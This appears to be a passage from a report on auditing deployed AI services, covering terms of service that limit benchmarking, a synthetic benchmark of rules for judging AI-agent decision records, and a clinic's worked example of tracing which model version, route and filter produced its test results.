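Outsiders also need permission to test, and six of the nine developers have terms that could prevent it. Cohere forbids using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and a company could stretch such a clause to cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

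In this sample, developers that scored higher on the scorecard weren't more open to testing. The three that don't restrict testing, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, all scored below the average. Cohere has the highest percentage, 62.9%, because two questions about chatbots don't apply to it.

The broader clauses may never affect an evaluator working for a clinic, who isn't building a rival model. But the evaluator might hesitate to publish an unfavourable result if the provider could close the account in response. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal *safe harbour* to protect good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

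### When a record answers the question

Even a provider that kept every record might not have the one an investigator needs. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, measures how often simple rules mistake the existence of a record for sufficient evidence. The benchmark has 64 invented cases. In each, an AI agent made a decision and left records in one of eight formats, such as a signed log or a delegation token. The investigator may need to know up to eight things:

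- who acted, and on whose authority
- what the agent did, and which data it touched
- which policy applied, and what the decision was based on
- which versions of the model and prompt were in use
- how strong the proof of all this is

Solozobov left the evidence complete in eight cases and removed or corrupted part of it in the other 56. A rule *overclaims* if it accepts a case that lacks a necessary answer.

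| Rule for accepting the evidence | Overclaims | Share of all 64 cases |
|---|---|---|
| A trace of the decision exists | 48 | 75% |
| The record has a valid format | 48 | 75% |
| A signed or chained log entry exists | 32 | 50% |
| Four kinds of document are all present | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes a check written for its format | 0 | 0% |

The two stricter rules also accepted all eight complete cases. Solozobov's own scoring program, which checks each of the eight answers separately, matched those rules on whole cases but classified only 56.25% of the individual answers correctly. It was much better at detecting that something was missing than at identifying what was missing.

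The rates depend on the design, since a rule that accepted everything would overclaim in 87.5% of cases. The cases are synthetic, and a fixed set of rules generated the correct answers, so the rates don't measure how often real investigators make this mistake. Still, eight cases are close to the clinic's situation because Solozobov removed the versions of the model, the prompt and the tools. The rule that looks for a trace accepted all eight. It would also accept the clinic's ten-field record, although that record can't show which system prompt was in use.

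### The clinic's four questions

The clinic's evaluator can now set out what it knows. Suppose that it graded the 400 test summaries and found 320 of the 344 from provider A acceptable (93.0%) and 48 of the 56 from provider B (85.7%), or 92% overall. With the fuller records from earlier sections, it could answer four questions:

| Question | Claim | Supporting record | Who vouches for it | What is still assumed |
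|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system answered? | The October release, at 16 bits from A and 8 bits from B | Hash and build of the weights, with a manifest for each provider | Each provider, plus the chip maker if the provider offers attestation | The manifest covers everything that affects the answers, and without attestation, the provider loaded what it listed |
| Which path did the requests take? | 344 went to A, and 56 to B after A failed | Gateway log or signed receipt for each request | The gateway's operator, or an attested gateway program | Each provider's internal routing was sound |
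| Did the output filter run? | It completed on 372 to 380 of the 400 summaries | Outcome of the check for each request | The providers | The filter recognises bad summaries, and the clinic's software obeys it |
| Do patients get the same service? | About 89% of patients' summaries are acceptable | Routes of the 5,000 patients' messages from the same week | The gateway's operator | The test messages resemble real ones, and neither provider treated them differently |

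The 89% comes from weighting each provider's result by its share of the patients' messages:

0.42 × 93.0% + 0.58 × 85.7% ≈ 88.8%

The estimate's sampling error is nearly 3 points, almost entirely because only 56 test messages went to provider B. If the evaluator had sent 200 messages to each provider, the error would have been about 1.6 points.

The evaluator could publish these results with the component hashes that Su and colleagues recommend, and should keep enough records for others to check the work. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the model and tokenizer versions, the software and hardware, the sampling settings, the exact requests, the scoring rules and hashes of the raw results. With these, someone can repeat the test under the same conditions, though the answers may differ.

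If a field is missing, the evaluator can usually still publish something narrower:

| Missing field | Claim that remains |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Services sold as the October release gave these results |
| Precision | A did better than B, and rounding may or may not be the reason |
| Outcome of the filter | Both providers list filter 5.2 as switched on |
| Routes of the patients' messages | Between 86% and 93% of patients' summaries are acceptable, before sampling error |
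| Routes of the test messages | 92% of these 400 summaries were acceptable |
| Time of the requests | The results hold for some unknown mixture of versions if a provider made a change during the test |

If every patient's message had gone to A, 93% of the summaries would be acceptable, and if every message had gone to B, 86% would be. The true figure has to lie between the two. This range is an example of a point in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) that incomplete evidence can still narrow down what a system did.

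The clinic's claim based on the developer's 98% refusal rate narrows in a similar way. Suppose the developer's safety report names the October snapshot and states that the developer tested it at 16 bits. The clinic can then connect the figure to provider A, relying on A's word that it serves that snapshot with the same safeguards. It can't connect the figure to provider B's 8-bit version, which handles 58% of the patients' messages. If the safety report gives only the model's family name, the clinic can't connect the figure to either provider, however good its own records are. The figure also rests on the developer's word. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews three vendors of tools for evaluating models and reporting the results, none of which cryptographically signs the results.
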